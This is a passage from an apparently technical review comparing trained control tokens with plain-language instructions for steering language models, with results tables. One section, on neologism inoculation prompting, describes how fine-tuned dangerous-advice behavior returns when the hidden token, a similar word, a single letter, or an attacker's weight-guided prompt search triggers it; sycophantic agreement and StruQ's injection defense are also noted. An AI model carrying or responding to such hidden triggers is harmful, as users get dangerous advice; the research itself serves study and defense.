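over the words of an answer y. Each example used one of ten paraphrases of the instruction, so that the token would not depend on a single wording. A larger model wrote the answers to 50,000 questions for each behavior.

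Control tokens and ordinary-language instructions worked about equally well for single behaviors. Qwen3-8B followed 91.7 percent of the instructions and 92.0 percent of the tokens. This is unsurprising, since each token had been trained to imitate an instruction.

### A token that combines behaviors

Radevski and colleagues then trained a composition token, which goes between two steering tokens to make the model apply both. They again trained the token to match the model's predictions under written instructions, this time with two instructions. They froze the steering tokens so that the composition token had to learn to combine them instead of changing what they meant. A penalty kept its embedding at a right angle to theirs.

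Training for the composition token used pairs drawn from 11 behaviors and never combined three. It left out German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of three sentences. An "unseen" combination includes at least one of these four. Each of the four had its own trained token, so the test covered new combinations, not new behaviors.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's replies that met every requirement, averaged over all orders of the behaviors. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst orders of three behaviors.

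| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples | Order gap, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 55.8 |
| Steering tokens joined by the word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 | 40.7 |
| Steering tokens with the composition token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 25.5 |
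| Composition token and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 15.2 |

With the composition token, the model did about 5 points better than with instructions on unseen pairs and triples, and about equally well on seen ones. With instructions, it did worse on unseen pairs than on seen ones because the unseen combinations were harder. For example, title case conflicts with German spelling rules. Missing training can't explain this drop, because the model wasn't trained on the instructions.

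On triples, order affected the tokens more than the instructions. Another table in the paper gives smaller gaps for the same model, but the gap is still larger for tokens (21.2 points) than for instructions (15.1 points). On pairs, order affected the tokens slightly less than the instructions.

Outside the Qwen family, the tokens' advantage mostly disappeared. The next table gives results for unseen combinations, in percent.

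| Model | Pairs, instructions | Pairs, tokens | Pairs, both | Triples, instructions | Triples, tokens | Triples, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 66.7 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.8 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
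| OLMo-7B | 56.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

Instructions worked slightly better than control tokens on Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B. Using both together usually gave the best result, and on Llama3-8B the combination beat either one alone by more than 12 points on triples.

The composition token worked less well with four behaviors. When Radevski and colleagues added a requirement to answer in JSON, Qwen3-14B met all four requirements 64.4 percent of the time with instructions, 53.5 percent with tokens and 67.5 percent with both. With tokens alone, the average gap between the best and worst order was 60 points.

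These results show that a trained token can sometimes beat an instruction given to an untrained model, but not how the instructions would have done with the same training. The steering tokens also started with some meaning, because each one was initialized as the average embedding of the words in its instruction. After training, the word closest to the token for French was still "French". The composition token, which started at zero, didn't end up close to any particular word.

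The evidence is also limited to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to requirements that a program can check, so it provides little information about tone or safety.

### Compressing a whole prompt

Some learned tokens replace a much longer text. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned models to compress instructions they had not seen before. They placed a gist token after the instruction and blocked all later tokens from attending to anything before it, so the model had to store what it needed from the instruction in its internal vectors at the gist token. Software can save and reuse these vectors. The token's embedding is the same for every instruction, and only the stored vectors differ.

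ChatGPT judged the answers against those of a model that could read the full instruction, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality. With one gist token, LLaMA-7B's win rate was 49.7 percent on new instructions similar to its training data and 45.8 percent on instructions written by people. On the second set, a model trained with a single keyword in place of each instruction won only 24.6 percent. One keyword leaves out most of an instruction, so this result is weak evidence of how a well-chosen phrase would perform.

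Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, kept the model frozen and trained a separate behavior-equivalent token for each prompt. They first trained a helper token that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it. The behavior-equivalent token then had two goals. Followed by the helper token, it had to make the model reproduce the original prompt, and in front of a user's question, it had to lead to the same answer as the full prompt. The combined loss was

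L = 0.1 L_prompt + 0.9 L_answer.

A token trained only to reproduce the prompt did not preserve the prompt's effect on the model. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.0 percent of school math problems with the full prompt, 2.5 percent with that token, and 81.7 percent with the behavior-equivalent token.

On average, the token kept 98.9 percent of the full prompt's score across four models and two tasks. This figure overstates how well the token replaces the prompt when a model already does well without it. In a role-playing test, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 60.4 percent without a prompt, 69.3 percent with the full prompt and 66.2 percent with the token, so the token recovered about 65 percent of the prompt's gain. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives 97 percent.

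Both methods are mainly meant to save computing power. For the math prompt of about 1,600 tokens, the behavior-equivalent token cut the time before the first word of Llama's answer by 55 percent. But changing the prompt means training a new token, and Dong and colleagues estimate that a token must be used about 481 times before it saves more computation than its training took.

### The same examples with a token or a sentence

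Africa and Holmes (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on the same examples. The inoculation prompt, which labels the unwanted behavior only during training, was either a sentence such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" or a new token.

They first gave the token a meaning, using about a thousand pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request, but only one showed the unwanted behavior. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the token's rows in the input and output matrices, on tasks such as naming the behavior with the token or deciding which of two answers showed more of it. After the main fine-tuning, they deleted these rows so that no typed text could produce the token.

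To separate the effect of this preparation from that of the token, they also trained a version of the English label on the same pairs. A sentence has no rows of its own, so they used a small adapter, which has far more trainable numbers than two rows. The table gives averages over the three models and two topics, sports and finance. A judge model scored the advice from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it was. The last column covers replies to unrelated open questions when a user typed the English label or a close variant.

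| Label in fine-tuning | Prepared with the pairs | Danger score without the label | Misaligned replies with the typed label, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence | no | 0.126 | 17.9 |
| English sentence | yes | 0.123 | 25.7 |
| New token | no | 0.152 | 2.0 |
| New token | yes | 0.129 | 1.8 |

Without a label, the prepared token did about as well as the English sentence, which needed no preparation. The unprepared token did somewhat worse, but the difference was clear in only three of the six combinations of model and topic. Preparation seems to have given the token the kind of meaning that the English words already had for the model.

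The token's advantage is in the last column, but the comparison is uneven because the typed sentence is the training label for only two of the four versions. The token hides the behavior better than a sentence does but doesn't remove it, since the bad advice returned when Africa and Holmes put the token's rows back into the model.

The token's unique id was not enough to hide the behavior. The unprepared token had the same embedding as the word "thing", and on two of the models, typing "thing" brought the bad advice back almost as strongly as the token itself. When another version of the token started from a random embedding, typing the letter "z" triggered the behavior in Qwen. With the prepared token, none of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score on sports and finance more than 0.02 above the original model's. However, when an attacker used a model's weights to search for a prompt, the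 behavior came back in Gemma nearly as strongly as it did with an English label.

Initializing the token's embedding from a related word made its behavior easier to trigger in ordinary English. When the embedding started as a copy of the one for "dangerous", the English label produced misaligned replies 23 percent of the time in Gemma. Starting near related words may help a token work as an instruction, as in Radevski and colleagues' method, but it is a drawback when users should not be able to trigger the behavior.

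The token also failed on some tasks. Without a label, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4 percent of the time after training with the token and 20.1 percent after training with the English label. In OLMo, training with the token suppressed some of the harmless behavior the model was supposed to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their quarantine token with an ordinary inoculation prompt, but the model that used the token had also been trained on 300 million tokens of documents explaining what quarantine meant. No model was trained on the same documents with an ordinary phrase in place of the token. In reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice, the best token version kept misalignment low in every run, while the ordinary prompt failed in at least one. The ordinary prompt worked better when the model was also rewarded for following formatting instructions.

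### Readable and meaningless labels in pretraining

Labels on pretraining documents provide a cleaner test of whether prior meaning helps. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They omitted the labels for the last tenth of training so the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 percent on ten tasks, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained without labels.

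When they replaced every domain with a random string, the average was also 56.7 percent. The model apparently needed to know only which documents belonged together, not what the label meant. They trained each version once, so they could have missed a small difference. The random strings were also ordinary text instead of reserved ids.

One advantage of readable labels is that people can make up new ones after training. Gao and colleagues invented web addresses to suit the test tasks, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. Adding these addresses to the prompt raised the labelled model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 percent and had almost no effect on the standard model. A new random string would presumably give the model no information, since it would have no connection to any site or topic.

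*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested new vocabulary entries by placing the same five learned tokens in front of most training sequences. The resulting model averaged 47.1 percent on nine tasks, compared with 46.7 percent without labels and 47.7 percent with full web addresses. Because the five tokens never varied, they carried no information about a particular document. Recent models also use readable labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining with text labels for a document's type, language, domain and source.

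The closest comparison in safety labelling is between two kinds of text label, neither of which uses a reserved id. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports that labels with a toxicity score cut the probability of toxic output by 54 percent, and labels written as sentences cut it by 61 percent. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which reused both formats, the labels looked like "toxicity: 0.1" and "This is a non-toxic post." The labels differ in content as well as wording, because the score gives a number and the sentence gives a category.

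### Refusal, abstention and other behaviors

*A2D* (2025) describes safety training for diffusion language models, which can fill in text in any order. It compared four tokens as the refusal signal: an unused reserved token, the common word "the", the rarer word "claim" and the model's existing end-of-text token. All four protected about equally well, but only the end-of-text token left the model's general ability intact. The reserved token therefore had no clear advantage over an arbitrary word. Because neither word has anything to do with refusing, the experiment can't show how a reserved token would compare with a phrase such as "I can't help with that."

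SafeToken had mixed results against a written safety reminder, and the comparison was uneven because only SafeToken was trained. StruQ compares reserved markers with text ones more fairly, using them to separate instructions from data. With the same training and filter, the reserved markers protected barely better than the text ones.

For abstention, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared training with and without the IDK token, but did not replace the token with a phrase. A fair test could keep the same questions and weights and train one version to write "I don't know" instead of the token. It would also have to count abstentions that use different wording, which Cohen and colleagues' models sometimes produced despite having a token.

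No one appears to have published a fair comparison of control tokens and ordinary-language instructions for refusals in ordinary chat models, abstention, red flags, deleting text or switching reasoning on and off. The studies of plain-language tool calls changed other things besides the format, so they don't isolate its effect.

Even if a phrase worked equally well for these behaviors, a developer might still prefer a token when a handler has to react to it. A handler that deletes a reply whenever the model writes "let me start over" would also delete a short story in which a character says those words.
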